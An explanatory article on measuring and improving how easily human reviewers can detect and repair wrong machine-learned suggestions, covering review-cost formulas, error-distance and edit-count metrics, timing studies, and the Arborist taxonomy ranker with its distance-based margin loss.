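# Designing machine-learned suggestions so that people can easily correct the wrong ones

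## What a reviewer does with a suggestion, and what a wrong one costs

Many computer systems propose an answer and leave a person to check it. For example, shop software fills in a category for a new product, and hospital software proposes a diagnosis or drafts a note. A *suggestion* is whatever the system proposes, whether one answer, a ranked list or a draft. The *reviewer* is the person, usually an expert, who accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. Developers tend to compare such systems by how often the suggestions are right, which doesn't measure how much work the wrong ones create.

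### One clock, several wrong categories

Suppose a curator at an online shop has to place a bedside clock with a built-in light in a tree of product categories. Shopify, which supplies software to online shops, describes almost this case in its help pages and puts the clock under Home & Garden > Decor > Clocks > Alarm Clocks because its main function is as an alarm clock. Shopify's software suggests a category based on the product's name, description and images. If the description is mostly about the light, the curator may open the page to find a lamp category already selected.

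The curator reads the product details and the category. Noticing that the category is wrong is *detection*, and finding and entering the right one is *repair*. On Shopify, the curator repairs a category by typing a name and picking from the matches, or by clicking down through the levels of the tree. The curator then saves the product, which confirms any suggestion that nobody has edited. If the curator misses the error, the clock goes on sale as a lamp. Accepting a wrong suggestion like this is *over-reliance*, and it may later harm someone other than the curator. Shopify's tax service uses the category to set the sales tax rate, and the company warns that collecting the wrong amount can create financial or legal liability.

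*Accuracy* is the share of suggestions that are right as given. The wrong lamp category counts as one error, the same as any other wrong category. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) defines accuracy more broadly, as being correct enough for the purpose "without requiring frequent, costly human verification", which includes the effort of checking. The narrow definition is more useful here because it allows equally accurate sets of suggestions to differ in how much effort they take to check.

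*Correctability* is how little effort a reviewer needs to notice wrong suggestions and turn them into right answers. In a category tree, a rough measure of part of that effort is the *error distance*, the number of links between the wrong category and the right one. If the software had selected Clocks, one level too high, the curator would be one link from Alarm Clocks. A neighbouring category such as wall clocks would be two links away, up to Clocks and down again. If lamps sit at Home & Garden > Lighting > Lamps, they are five links away, two up and three down. Choosing wall clocks would therefore be a *near error*, and choosing lamps would be a *far error*.

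The distance between a wrong suggestion and the right category matters only if it is measured in the structure the reviewer searches. A curator who types "alarm" into the search box gets to the right category equally fast from lamps and from wall clocks. An error that is quick to repair may also be hard to see. Any curator would notice that shirts was the wrong category, but might well miss wall clocks on the three-hundredth product of the day.

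People who work with suggestions seem to care how much effort an error takes to fix, as well as whether there is one. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, asked 49 professional programmers to rate short pieces of code written by the models of that time. Rated value tracked the expected effort of fixing the code (a correlation of 0.94) more closely than it tracked perceived correctness (0.87). Programmers still rated 42% of the pieces that failed their tests as at least somewhat useful. One of these failed only because it didn't take an absolute value, which a programmer can add in a moment. The study is good evidence about repair, although the effort was estimated rather than timed. It is poor evidence about detection, because each programmer saw a correct solution next to the model's code, which made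 errors much easier to find than in ordinary work.

### The cost of an item

A simple formula puts the steps of the review together:

cost per item = v + (1 − a)·q·r + (1 − a)·(1 − q)·L

Here v is the time the reviewer spends checking a suggestion and a is the accuracy, so 1 − a is the share of suggestions that are wrong. The reviewer catches an error with probability q and then spends time r repairing it. With probability 1 − q the reviewer misses the error, which later takes L seconds of somebody's time.

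The formula is an illustration. It assumes that reviewers accept every correct suggestion, that every repair succeeds, and that every check takes the same amount of time. Real reviewers sometimes overturn a correct suggestion, which wastes time or even introduces an error.

Beck, Killamsetty and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Active Learning*, use a simpler version that counts only the time to verify a right label and the time to replace a wrong one. They measured both by having volunteers label about a hundred images from each of four collections, with suggested labels that were right half the time. Replacing a wrong label took three to four times as long as verifying a right one. Beck and colleagues discarded the images that volunteers got wrong, so this ratio covers only errors that volunteers caught, and their formula does not account for missed errors.

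In a hypothetical comparison, the designers of system A prioritize accuracy. System B is wrong more often, but most of its errors are close to the right answer, so reviewers can correct them faster but are somewhat more likely to miss them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (a) | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Chance of catching an error (q) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Repair time (r) | 60 s | 20 s |
| Checking time (v) | 10 s | 10 s |
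| Errors caught per 1,000 items | 180 | 192 |
| Errors missed per 1,000 items | 20 | 48 |
| Cost per item, leaving out missed errors | 20.8 s | 13.8 s |
| Cost per item if a missed error costs 600 s | 32.8 s | 42.6 s |

If we ignore missed errors, the less accurate system is clearly better, saving the reviewer nearly two hours over a thousand items. System A would need an accuracy of about 93% to match it, and reaching that could take a team a long time.

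When missed errors are included, the better system depends on L, the loss from each one. System B saves about 7 seconds an item but lets through 28 more errors per thousand, so it is better only if L is below about 250 seconds. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for AI assistance in general, dividing the time saved by the additional errors missed, and calls it the break-even defect cost. The threshold is useful because people can calculate it without first agreeing on how much an error matters. System B is the better choice for a shop where a colleague can move a misplaced clock in a minute, but system A is better if the wrong category means months of wrong sales tax.

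Neither accuracy alone nor a single figure for "effort to correct" could have settled that choice. If the designers of system B halve its repair time to 10 seconds, the threshold rises from about 250 seconds to about 320. If they instead leave repair time unchanged and help reviewers catch 90% of the errors, the threshold rises to 1,620 seconds (27 minutes). The time spent per item, not counting missed errors, also rises slightly because reviewers repair more errors. Faster repair saves reviewers time, while better detection reduces missed errors, so a team that measures only the two combined will not know which one it needs to improve.

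Leaving L out also makes a reviewer who catches nothing look like the best one, because that reviewer spends only 10 seconds an item. In Lijo's thought experiment, two analysts receive the same AI-drafted brief with two wrong figures in it. One checks the draft against its sources, fixes both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. If only their time is counted, the careless analyst comes out 28 minutes ahead, but whoever finds the wrong figures will have to spend that time instead.

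### Slower checking and better detection

The example fixes checking time at 10 seconds, but reviewers can spend longer. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who checks for time V has a 1 − e^(−V/κ) chance of finding an existing error, where κ is the average time it takes to find one. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also uses a curve of this shape, with diminishing returns to effort.

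For system B, catching 80% of errors in 10 seconds implies a κ of about 6.2 seconds, so catching 90% would take 14.3 seconds. That raises the time per item, before counting missed errors, to 18.6 seconds, which is still below system A's. If system A is unchanged, the threshold settles at about 540 seconds (9 minutes), compared with 27 minutes when the same improvement in detection took no extra time. The reviewer spends the additional 4.3 seconds on every item, including the 760 in a thousand where the suggestion was right. A design that makes errors easier to see, which in the model means a smaller κ, avoids this extra time.

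How carefully reviewers check also depends on what they believe about the system. In an experiment by Lijo, a reviewer told that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they really were checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer was an AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so these numbers do not carry over to people. Still, q depends on both the system and the reviewer, so the same suggestions can have a different q with a different reviewer.

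### When every error has the same price

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) had already argued, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, that the most accurate model may be the wrong one to deploy. They modelled a person who either accepts a recommendation or solves the case unaided for a fixed penalty. They then trained classifiers to improve the combined result of person and model, which favours being right where the person would rely on the model, even if it makes more errors elsewhere. On one artificial dataset, a simple classifier lost more than 16 percentage points of accuracy while the pair's score rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On hospital mortality data, the same training method lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.765. The argument is sound in principle, but the gains were unreliable when Bansal and colleagues scored actual decisions.

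In that model, a person who rejects a recommendation starts again from scratch, so a near error takes as much work to fix as a far one. *The Science of Rejection* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) likewise expresses the cost of a wrong prediction as a multiple of the cost of handling the item without the model. Huang and colleagues have the worker redo the whole task after detecting an error, and consider partial redoing only as an extension. These simplifications are reasonable for deciding when to trust a model at all, but they leave out correctability, which exists only where r and q depend on *which* wrong answer the reviewer is looking at.

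### Other names, and what designers already advise

The closest concept in the research literature is "human-friendliness". In *Expanding Knowledge Graphs with Humans in the Loop*, Manzoor, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues (2022) use the word for a method that limits the effort people need to fix its wrong predictions. They studied Pinterest's tree of interests, where eight curators had spent a month placing 6,000 new entries by hand, at about a minute and a half each. Their definition uses distance in the tree as a proxy for the effort of fixing an error, and doesn't cover the effort of noticing it. *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* uses "controllability" for "how easily and to what extent an automated result can be manually modified", which also concerns fixing errors, but as a property of the interface. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Piorkowski, Ostrand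 and colleagues use a broader category, "interaction measures", which includes the edits a user makes and the time the task takes. They separate these from measures of the model and of how people feel about using it.

Technology companies give their designers similar advice. Microsoft's *Guideline 9*, "Support efficient correction", tells designers to "Make it easy to edit, refine, or recover when the AI system is wrong." Its example is a navigation app that lets the driver change one stretch of a recommended route, for instance to avoid a road under construction, and keep the rest. *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of Google PAIR's People + AI Guidebook, covers this under the heading "Provide paths forward from failure". It advises that the easiest path is often to let the user take over, provided that the user knows the situation, what to do next and how to do it. The chapter calls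 the cases behind L "background errors", which neither the user nor the system detects. It warns that user feedback is unlikely to reveal these errors and recommends a dedicated process for finding them.

Apple's *Corrections* states the limits more bluntly. It says designers should weigh a feature's benefit against the effort of correcting it, since people will drop the feature if doing the task themselves seems easier, and should "never rely on corrections to make up for low-quality results". The formula partly supports this, because every wrong suggestion that reviewers miss still adds a loss of L, even when repair is instant. But none of these guidelines includes a way to tell how much accuracy an easier repair is worth, which is the question systems A and B raise.

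Correcting a suggestion is separate from retraining the model on the correction. When the curator moves the clock to Alarm Clocks, that product stays correct even if the software never learns from the change. Retraining may raise accuracy on later products, but it doesn't recover the minute the curator spent on this one. Google PAIR puts "Return control to the user" and "Create opportunities for feedback" under separate headings, and Apple advises using corrections to update a model only after making sure that this will improve results. Microsoft, however, offers a pattern in which the user's edit also serves as feedback and the interface makes this clear.

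According to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people whose only role is to correct a model for its own training can come to underrate its accuracy and trust it less. Earlier work that the paper reviews found that users who felt their feedback changed nothing were more frustrated than users who couldn't give any. If curators are given a correction box, their corrections should at least change the product on the screen.

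## Measuring how hard wrong suggestions are to fix

The formula includes repair time. Timing people is slow, so developers mostly count something a computer can work out from a test set with known answers, such as links in a tree or edits to a text. These counts estimate how much work it takes to repair errors, but leave out almost all the work of detecting them.

### Positions in a ranked list

Suppose the shop software ranks all the categories instead of choosing one. *Recall at 1* is the share of items for which the right answer comes first. If each item has one right answer, this is the same as accuracy. *Mean reciprocal rank* (MRR) also gives some credit for lower positions:

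MRR = (1/n) · Σ 1/rankᵢ

Here n is the number of items and rankᵢ is the position of the right answer for item i. A right answer in first place scores 1, in second place 0.5 and in tenth place 0.1.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is a common way to compare ranking methods, but it is a poor measure of a reviewer's work, which is about the same for each entry read. When the right answer slips from first place to second, the item's score falls by 0.5 and the reviewer reads one more entry, but when it slips from tenth to twentieth, the score falls by only 0.05 and the reviewer reads ten more. Suppose model X ranks the right category first for one product and twentieth for another, while model Y ranks it second for both. Model X has the higher MRR (0.525 against 0.5), although its reviewer reads 19 wrong entries and model Y's reviewer reads two.

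The *number of entries read before the right one*, which is the average of rank − 1, is a closer measure of the reviewer's work. It is 9.5 for model X and 1 for model Y. This is accurate only if reviewers start at the top, recognize the right answer at once and never give up. In an example from Manzoor and colleagues, the software had to place "python" in Pinterest's tree of interests. Its list began with monkey, coding, band, Monty Python and science, and the right answer, reptiles, was somewhere below. A curator would probably have stopped reading by then and searched the tree. It is therefore better to count only the entries on the screen and to report separately how often the right answer is not among them.

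### Distances in a category tree

When the software suggests a single category, the usual measure is the error distance, which is zero for a right suggestion. A team can average it in two ways:

distance over all items = sum of error distances ÷ number of items

distance over wrong items = sum of error distances ÷ number of wrong items

Manzoor and colleagues express both as percentages of the longest distance between any two entries in the tree. Even random guesses score about 42% on Pinterest's tree, so a low percentage is not necessarily good.

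Researchers in image classification often measure distance by the height of the *lowest common ancestor*, the most specific category that contains both the suggestion and the right answer, instead of counting links. For wall clocks and alarm clocks, that ancestor is Clocks, one level up, so the distance is 1 instead of 2. They call the average distance over wrong items "mistake severity" and the average over all items "average hierarchical distance".

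### The trap in averaging over wrong items only

Suppose model A makes 20 errors in 100 suggestions, all at distance 4. Model B makes the same 20 errors and 10 new ones at distance 1, so it is strictly worse. Yet from model A to model B, the average distance over wrong suggestions falls from 4 to 3, because the new errors are small. The average over all suggestions rises from 0.8 to 0.9, which correctly reflects the extra corrections.

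The same problem occurs with real models. *Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025) compares methods on photographs of 1,010 species. A standard classifier is right about 71% of the time. A method by Barz and Denzler, which uses the tree in training, is right about 37% of the time but has a lower distance when only wrong items are counted.

| | Accuracy | Distance over wrong items | Distance over all items |
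|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (links) | 80% | 4 | 0.8 |
| Model B (links) | 70% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Standard classifier, species (height) | 70.9% | 2.23 | 0.65 |
| Barz and Denzler's method, species (height) | 37.4% | 1.99 | 1.24 |

Sani and Anand also criticize the average over all items, because it favours accurate models and does not capture how severe the errors are. This average equals the error rate multiplied by the average distance over wrong items, so out of 100 items, 20 errors at distance 4 and 80 errors at distance 1 both give 0.8. A reviewer would hardly consider those two systems equal, with 20 errors to notice in one and 80 in the other. A measure that improves when there are fewer errors is still reasonable for estimating total workload, but it is inadequate on its own.

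Their other objection is that both averages depend on the shape of the tree. The standard classifier's average distance over wrong items is 2.23 in the species tree, which has seven levels, and 6.95 in another tree with twelve, but its errors aren't necessarily three times as hard to fix in the second tree. In a tree of 100 aircraft types, 13 types have no near neighbours, so any error on them counts as the maximum distance.

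Sani and Anand propose a replacement, the Hierarchically Ordered Preference Score (HOPS), which scores the whole ranked list. The ideal list has the right category first, then its siblings, then its cousins, and so on.

HOPS = 1 − s / s_max

Here s adds up the differences between the model's order and the ideal order, with more weight near the top, and s_max is the same sum for the worst possible order. On a collection of everyday images, the standard classifier and Sani and Anand's own training method have the same accuracy (77.8%) and nearly the same distance over all items (0.52 and 0.49), but their HOPS scores are 0.54 and 0.93. Almost all of that difference comes from the order below first place, which matters only if the reviewer sees a list. If the score covers only the first answer, HOPS equals accuracy, so it can't replace error distance for a system that shows one suggestion. Sani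 and Anand tested HOPS on image collections but not with reviewers.

### Edits to a text

For a drafted text, the simplest count is the *edit distance*, also known as Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the corrected version. Translation researchers more often count words. Their *human-targeted translation edit rate* (HTER) compares a machine translation with the version a person made by correcting it:

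HTER = (words inserted, deleted or substituted + blocks of words moved) ÷ words in the corrected version

A score of 0 means the editor changed nothing. *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), a collection of edited replies to hate speech and misinformation, uses 0.4 as the threshold for heavy editing. Its English dialogues average 0.51, and editors spent 286 seconds on each turn of the conversation.

HTER is easy to calculate from saved drafts, but a small edit can repair a serious error. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 15 mg changes only two characters, but noticing the error may require going through the patient's chart. To account for this, *LocQE* (2026), a method for predicting translation quality, uses a rule of thumb that deducts 20 extra points from a translation's score if the reviewer had to change a number, a web address or a term that should have stayed untranslated. *LocQE* also avoids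 word-level edit rates because they are unstable on short texts. Changing one word of a three-word text, for example, gives a rate of 0.33.

The score also depends on the editor. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators and language-technology experts corrected the same systems' output, and the translators' average HTER was more than 10 points lower on a 100-point scale, possibly because they were used to guidelines that discourage unnecessary edits. Errors that the editor misses don't add to the score, so a hospital that logs edits to drafted notes can't tell from a score of 0 whether a note was right or the doctor never read it.

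### Clicks on an image outline

Some medical software draws an outline around an organ or a tumour, and a reviewer clicks where the outline is wrong until it is good enough. Researchers measure how well the outline matches the correct one by their *overlap*, the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. The *number of clicks* (NoC) is the fewest clicks needed to bring the overlap to a target, often 90%.

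Some outlines never reach the target accuracy. According to *MMMS* (2025), researchers usually stop at 20 clicks and record a failure as 20. An outline that needs 21 clicks then counts the same as one that no amount of clicking would fix, so researchers should report the share of failures alongside the average number of clicks. In *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026), one set-up passed 80% overlap after three corrections, while another was still at 78.8% after seven. For two older models, the first correction made the outline worse, in one case cutting the overlap from 73% to 67%.

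The ultrasound comparison also lists seconds, but it didn't time doctors. It assumes 4 seconds for drawing a box and 2 seconds for each click, so drawing a box and correcting it with three clicks counts as 10 seconds. Similarly, *RClicks* (2024) uses "annotation time" to mean a number of clicks. It improves on the usual simulations by collecting real clicks, so its count better reflects where people click, but the count doesn't measure how long they looked at the image first.

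### Seconds

Correction time can be measured for every kind of output, and it includes reading and thinking. It should be measured over the whole item, because fast steps can add up to a slow task. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews an early experiment in which ten people corrected an image classifier that retrained as they worked. They reached the target in three to four minutes with an algorithm that took longer over each update but learned more from it, and needed more than ten minutes with one that updated faster.

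Researchers also have to decide which pauses to count. In a study of heart scans that Sporring describes, the measured time excluded any inactivity of 20 seconds or more. Half a minute spent studying a scan without touching the mouse would not have been counted, although it may have been the hardest part of the job. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) excluded only pauses longer than five minutes.

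Sarti and colleagues logged professional translators correcting machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Their statistical model explained 93% of the variation in editing time when it included who the translator was and which passage they were editing, and 41% when it did not. A team that times one system with fast reviewers and another with slow ones will therefore mostly measure the difference in the reviewers' speed.

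### Do the counts predict time?

For text, the number of edits partly predicts editing time, but how well it does so depends a good deal on how the edits are counted. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, had four accounting experts each correct the same 200 answers drafted by Claude 3 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2024. They also used existing records of five translators correcting 1,047 passages translated from English into Spanish. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with editing time, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It omits the minus signs for BLEU and BERTScore, which correlate negatively with time because they measure similarity.

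| Measure | Accounting answers | Translations (range over five translators) |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits (Levenshtein) | 0.68 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Word edits (HTER) | 0.42 | 0.26–0.38 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.62 | 0.28–0.37 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.63 | 0.32–0.41 |
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.55–0.73 |

HTER, the standard measure of effort in translation, does worst or close to worst. On the accounting answers, it explains 18% of the variation (the squared correlation), while character edits explain 46%. On the translations, character edits correlated more strongly with keystrokes (0.82–0.91) than with time, presumably because people also spend time reading and thinking.

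Devatine and Abraham's own measure, compression distance, counts how many new pieces a compression program needs to describe the corrected text when it already has the draft. Moving a paragraph therefore counts as roughly one piece instead of hundreds of characters. The accountants had an expert answer beside them and could paste from it. When Devatine and Abraham adjusted the measures to account for that answer, the correlation for compression distance rose to 0.81 and the one for character edits fell to 0.59. A count works better if it matches the ways people can edit. The expert answer must also have made errors easier to find, so the correlations may be lower in ordinary work, where finding them takes more of the time.

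*Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of timings, covering more than 17,000 sentence corrections by eight professional editors. Some sentences were originals and others had already been through a grammar tool. Predictions based on the number and type of edits had a correlation of only 0.565 with the time taken. They were typically off by at least 16 seconds, when an average correction took about half a minute and the tools saved about 4 seconds. They are useless for a single sentence, but an average over thousands may still show which tool saves more time. Rewording took editors the most time. Deciding whether a sentence needed correcting at all was also a large part of the work, which an edit count leaves out.

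A team also can't freely replace an edit count with an automatic quality score, because a passage can rate as difficult on one and not on the other. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) compares HTER-style edit rates with COMET, a model that predicts human ratings of translations. Longer passages had lower COMET scores but needed hardly any more editing per word.

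### Links, clicks and thought

The best measurements of how long people take to fix wrong suggestions in a tree come from an experiment by Manzoor and colleagues, in which 104 students placed new categories in part of Google's product tree. The software selected a parent category in advance, and half of these suggestions were wrong. The wrong suggestions were one link from the right answer for one group and five links away for the other. Students spent 16.5 seconds on a wrong suggestion one link away and 24.9 seconds, only about one and a half times as long, on one five links away.

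Most of that time did not depend on distance, since the two groups took 15.1 and 15.7 seconds even when the suggestions were right. Subtracting those times leaves 1.4 seconds for a near error and 9.2 for a far one, which is much closer to proportional to distance. However, two distances are too few to show how repair time grows with distance. Many repairs also failed, and students ended up with the right category for 75% of the near errors and 53% of the far ones.

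In another tree or interface, the number of links may be a poorer measure of effort. A category one level too narrow and a category one level too broad are both one link from the right one, but the curator fixes the first by moving up to its only parent and the second by choosing among all its children, of which there may be fifty. In the aircraft tree, many categories have only one child, so some links involve no choice. The interface matters too, since a menu that lists neighbouring categories together turns a two-link repair into one click. Counting the expected number of user actions in the real interface would account for the clicks, but not for the thought each repair requires. Telling an alarm clock from a clock radio may take a careful look at the category rules even if the two are listed side by side.

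One way to allow for such differences is to give some links more weight than others. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman, 2025) shows how much the scores then depend on the weights. It compares two invented models that are each right 18% of the time. The "cautious" model's errors are too broad, while the "aggressive" model's are mostly too specific or in a neighbouring category. When all links have equal weight, the cautious model scores 0.79 and the aggressive one 0.73, where 1 is perfect. On one of the weighted measures, the cautious model leads by 0.89 to 0.74 if most of the weight is near the bottom of the tree, but trails by 0.96 to 0.98 if most of it is near the top. Another weighted measure ranks a model that always picks the furthest category above the cautious one. No reviewers took part, so the comparison can't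 show which weights are right. A team that wants to use weights should base them on how long its own reviewers take to fix errors.

### What to report

Anyone comparing systems should report accuracy, average distance over all items, average distance over wrong items, and how long a sample of real reviews took. Reporting model B's 70% accuracy and its distance of 0.9 over all items, alongside its distance of 3 over wrong items, makes it clear that B is not an improvement on model A. They should also state how they measured distance and in which tree. For lists, texts and outlines, they should count entries read, edits or clicks instead of distance, again averaged over all items and over wrong items.

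The timed sample should include right suggestions so that the team can separate the time people spend checking a suggestion from the time they spend fixing it. It should also record whether the final answer was right. Sorting the times by error distance shows whether the number of links predicts how long a correction takes in the team's own interface. If it does, the team can compare the next few models by distance alone, and time people again when the interface or the tree changes.

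## Training a ranker whose wrong guesses land near the right answer

A team that can measure error distance can also train a model to reduce it. Ordinary training does not do this, because it reduces a number called the *loss*, which usually depends only on the probability the model gives the right answer. That loss is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to a neighbouring category or to one on the other side of the tree.

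*Expanding Taxonomies with Implicit Edge Semantics* (Manzoor, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces Arborist, a *ranker* trained with a loss that depends on how far a wrong guess is from the right answer. Arborist scores every category in a tree as a possible parent of a new one and lists them from highest score to lowest. In later work on human-friendliness, Manzoor and colleagues added a guarantee for categories the ranker has never seen and compared the method with more competitors.

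### Scoring a possible parent

Each category name enters Arborist as an *embedding*, a list of 300 numbers that another program has worked out from large amounts of text. Names that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. Similarity alone is a poor guide to parents, since a python has a lot in common with an anaconda and neither is the parent of the other. Arborist therefore transforms the child's embedding before comparing it with the parent's:

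s(u, v) = (eᵤ Mᵥ) · eᵥ

Here eᵤ and eᵥ are the embeddings of the child u and the possible parent v, and Mᵥ is the 300 × 300 table of numbers used for the transformation. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A higher score means v is a more likely parent.

The table has to vary with the parent because the links in Pinterest's tree mean different things. A city belongs under a country because it is in that country, while a type of dress belongs under dresses because it is a dress, and the tree doesn't record which kind each link is. A separate table for each of the 10,791 categories would take nearly a billion numbers, and each table could be trained only on its own category's children. Arborist instead mixes a small set of shared tables (128 in the later version), and a small neural network computes the mixture from the parent's embedding. This takes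 about 11.5 million numbers, and a category with few children benefits from training on the rest of the tree.

### A margin equal to the distance

Arborist learns from categories that curators have already placed. For each one, training tries to make the true parent v outscore every false parent v′ by at least the number of links between the two:

s(u, v) ≥ s(u, v′) + d(v, v′)

The required lead, d(v, v′), is the *margin*. Rankers of this type typically use the same margin for every wrong answer. When the true parent's lead is too small, the shortfall goes into the loss:

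loss for u = Σ max(0, s(u, v′) − s(u, v) + d(v, v′))

The sum runs over all false parents.

Suppose a tree's root has two children, Animals and Technology. Animals contains Reptiles and Mammals, and Technology contains Coding. The new category is "python", and its true parent is Reptiles.

| Possible parent | Score | Links from Reptiles | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.2 | 4 | 1.2 − 1.0 + 4 = 4.2 |
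| Reptiles (true) | 1.0 | 0 | – |
| Mammals | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 − 1.0 + 2 = 1.5 |
| Animals | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Root | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Technology | −2 | 3 | 0 |

The loss is 4.2 + 1.5 = 5.7. The ranker suggests Coding, so the actual error distance is 4. Mammals adds to the loss even though it scores below Reptiles, because the gap is only 0.5 and the margin is 2. Training lowers the scores of both wrong answers relative to Reptiles, stopping for Mammals once the gap is 2 points and for Coding once it is 4.

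### Why the loss is never smaller than the error distance

Take one training category u with a single true parent v, and let t be the category the ranker puts first.

1. Since t has the highest score of all, s(u, t) − s(u, v) is zero or more.
2. If t is wrong, it is one of the false parents in the sum. Its shortfall is at least s(u, t) − s(u, v) + d(v, t), which by step 1 is at least d(v, t). That is the error distance.
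3. None of the other shortfalls is negative, so the whole loss for u is also at least the error distance.
4. If t is right, the error distance is zero, and the loss can't be less than that.
5. Adding up all the training categories, the total loss is at least the total error distance.

In the example, step 2 gives 4.2 ≥ 4 and step 3 gives 5.7 ≥ 4.

The same steps work for any margin. If every margin is 1, they show that the loss is at least the number of wrong suggestions. If the margin is the distance, the loss is at least the total number of links between suggestions and right answers, and that total is a better estimate of the reviewer's work. The margin could also be a repair time in seconds.

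Training needs a substitute like this loss, which responds to small changes in the scores. The error distance changes only when a different category ranks first, so most small adjustments to the model leave it unchanged, and it can't be used to determine which adjustments to make.

The proof assumes that each category has only one parent. This is true of Pinterest's tree, but the 2020 paper also allows several parents. Suppose "python" belonged under both Reptiles and Coding, and the ranker chose Coding. The distance to Reptiles would be 4, but the sum would no longer include Coding, because Coding is a true parent. With several parents, the bound holds only for the distance to the nearest true parent, which is probably the distance a curator cares about.

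### How much the guarantee is worth

Suppose Mammals and Coding swap scores in the example. The ranker now suggests Mammals, which is two links away instead of four. The shortfalls become 2.2 and 3.5, so the loss is still 5.7, no lower for the near error than for the far one. Only a small loss limits how far off the top suggestion can be. If the loss is below 4, the top suggestion cannot be Coding. Below 2, it cannot be Mammals either, and below 1, it can only be Reptiles.

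A loss that small is hard to reach in a large tree. Each training category at Pinterest had about 8,000 false parents, and two categories in the tree are 7.74 links apart on average. If all the scores were equal, the loss for one category would be around 62,000, although no error can be longer than 16 links. The bound rules out nothing unless the average shortfall per false parent is below 0.002. Manzoor and colleagues report how far the suggestions were from the right answers but not the final training loss, so their bound may well rule out nothing. Since the proof uses only the shortfall of the top suggestion, the largest single shortfall would also bound the error. It would be 4.2 in the example, and it does not accumulate across false parents as the tree grows.

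The models the team trained also differ from the one in the proof. Using all 8,000 false parents took more than the 512 GB of memory on their servers, so they drew 5,000 at random for each category. In 2020 they had used only five or ten, favouring those whose embeddings resembled the child's. If the draw leaves out the top suggestion, the loss omits its shortfall. In the example, drawing only Mammals and Animals gives a loss of 1.5, well below the actual distance of 4. When 5,000 of the 8,000 are drawn, any particular false parent has about a three in eight chance of being left out.

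The 2020 version also squeezed scores and margins into the range from 0 to 1 and took logarithms to avoid numerical problems, so its loss isn't measured in links. In both versions, the final model was the one with the best reciprocal rank on held-out categories, because choosing by the loss gave worse rankings. These choices are sensible, but the proof doesn't cover the ranker they produce. This hardly matters for training categories, because anyone with the ranker can run it on them and count the links.

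New categories matter more, and for them the later paper offers a second bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error distance ≤ average training loss + D·√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where D is the longest distance in the tree and n is the number of training categories. With Pinterest's 6,711 training categories and 95% confidence, the last term is only 0.27 links. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value.

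The inequality applies only to a ranker chosen before looking at the data, but Manzoor and colleagues mistakenly apply it to a ranker they had fitted to those same categories. A ranker that had memorized every training category could have zero loss, and the formula would then put its average error on new categories at no more than 0.27 links, even though memorizing doesn't help there. A valid version would need an extra term that grows with the model's flexibility.

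A simpler remedy is to apply Hoeffding's inequality to categories that the model never trained on. On the benchmark's 2,872 test categories, the average distance was 2.05 links, and the inequality gives a margin of error of 0.41. A team could therefore be fairly confident that the average would stay below 2.5 links if future categories resemble the test ones. They may not, because the test categories were sampled at random from old interests and curators will be adding new trends.

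### The Pinterest benchmark

The benchmark's test categories make up 30% of the categories at the ends of the tree's branches. The table gives distances in links, converted from percentages of the tree's 16-link diameter.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Right parent first | Links, all items | Links, wrong items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arborist, Pinterest embeddings | 58.48% | 45.1% | 2.05 | 3.73 |
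| Arborist, general embeddings | 55.30% | 42.1% | 2.33 | 4.03 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 58.48% | 44.9% | 2.28 | 4.30 |
| Triplet matching network | 50.95% | 39.6% | 2.29 | 3.79 |

The transformer, a small relative of the models behind chatbots, has the same reciprocal rank as Arborist and almost the same accuracy. Because the two make about as many errors as each other, we can compare how far their wrong guesses fall from the right parent without the usual bias towards models that make extra near errors. Arborist's wrong guesses are 23.34% of the diameter away, or about 3.7 links, and the transformer's are 26.87%, or about 4.3 links. If curators needed as long per link as the students in the timed experiment, Arborist's closer guesses would save them about one second per wrong suggestion, a small gain with no loss of accuracy.

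It is less clear that the margin made Arborist's wrong guesses land closer to the right answer. Arborist's best result uses embeddings from Pinterest's own text, while the transformer had only the category names and what it had learned from other text. With general embeddings, Arborist's wrong guesses lose about half of their advantage in distance. The triplet matching network, an earlier method for expanding trees, has no distance guarantee and still comes within 0.06 links of Arborist. Distances in links for Arborist with a constant margin would settle the matter, but they are missing.

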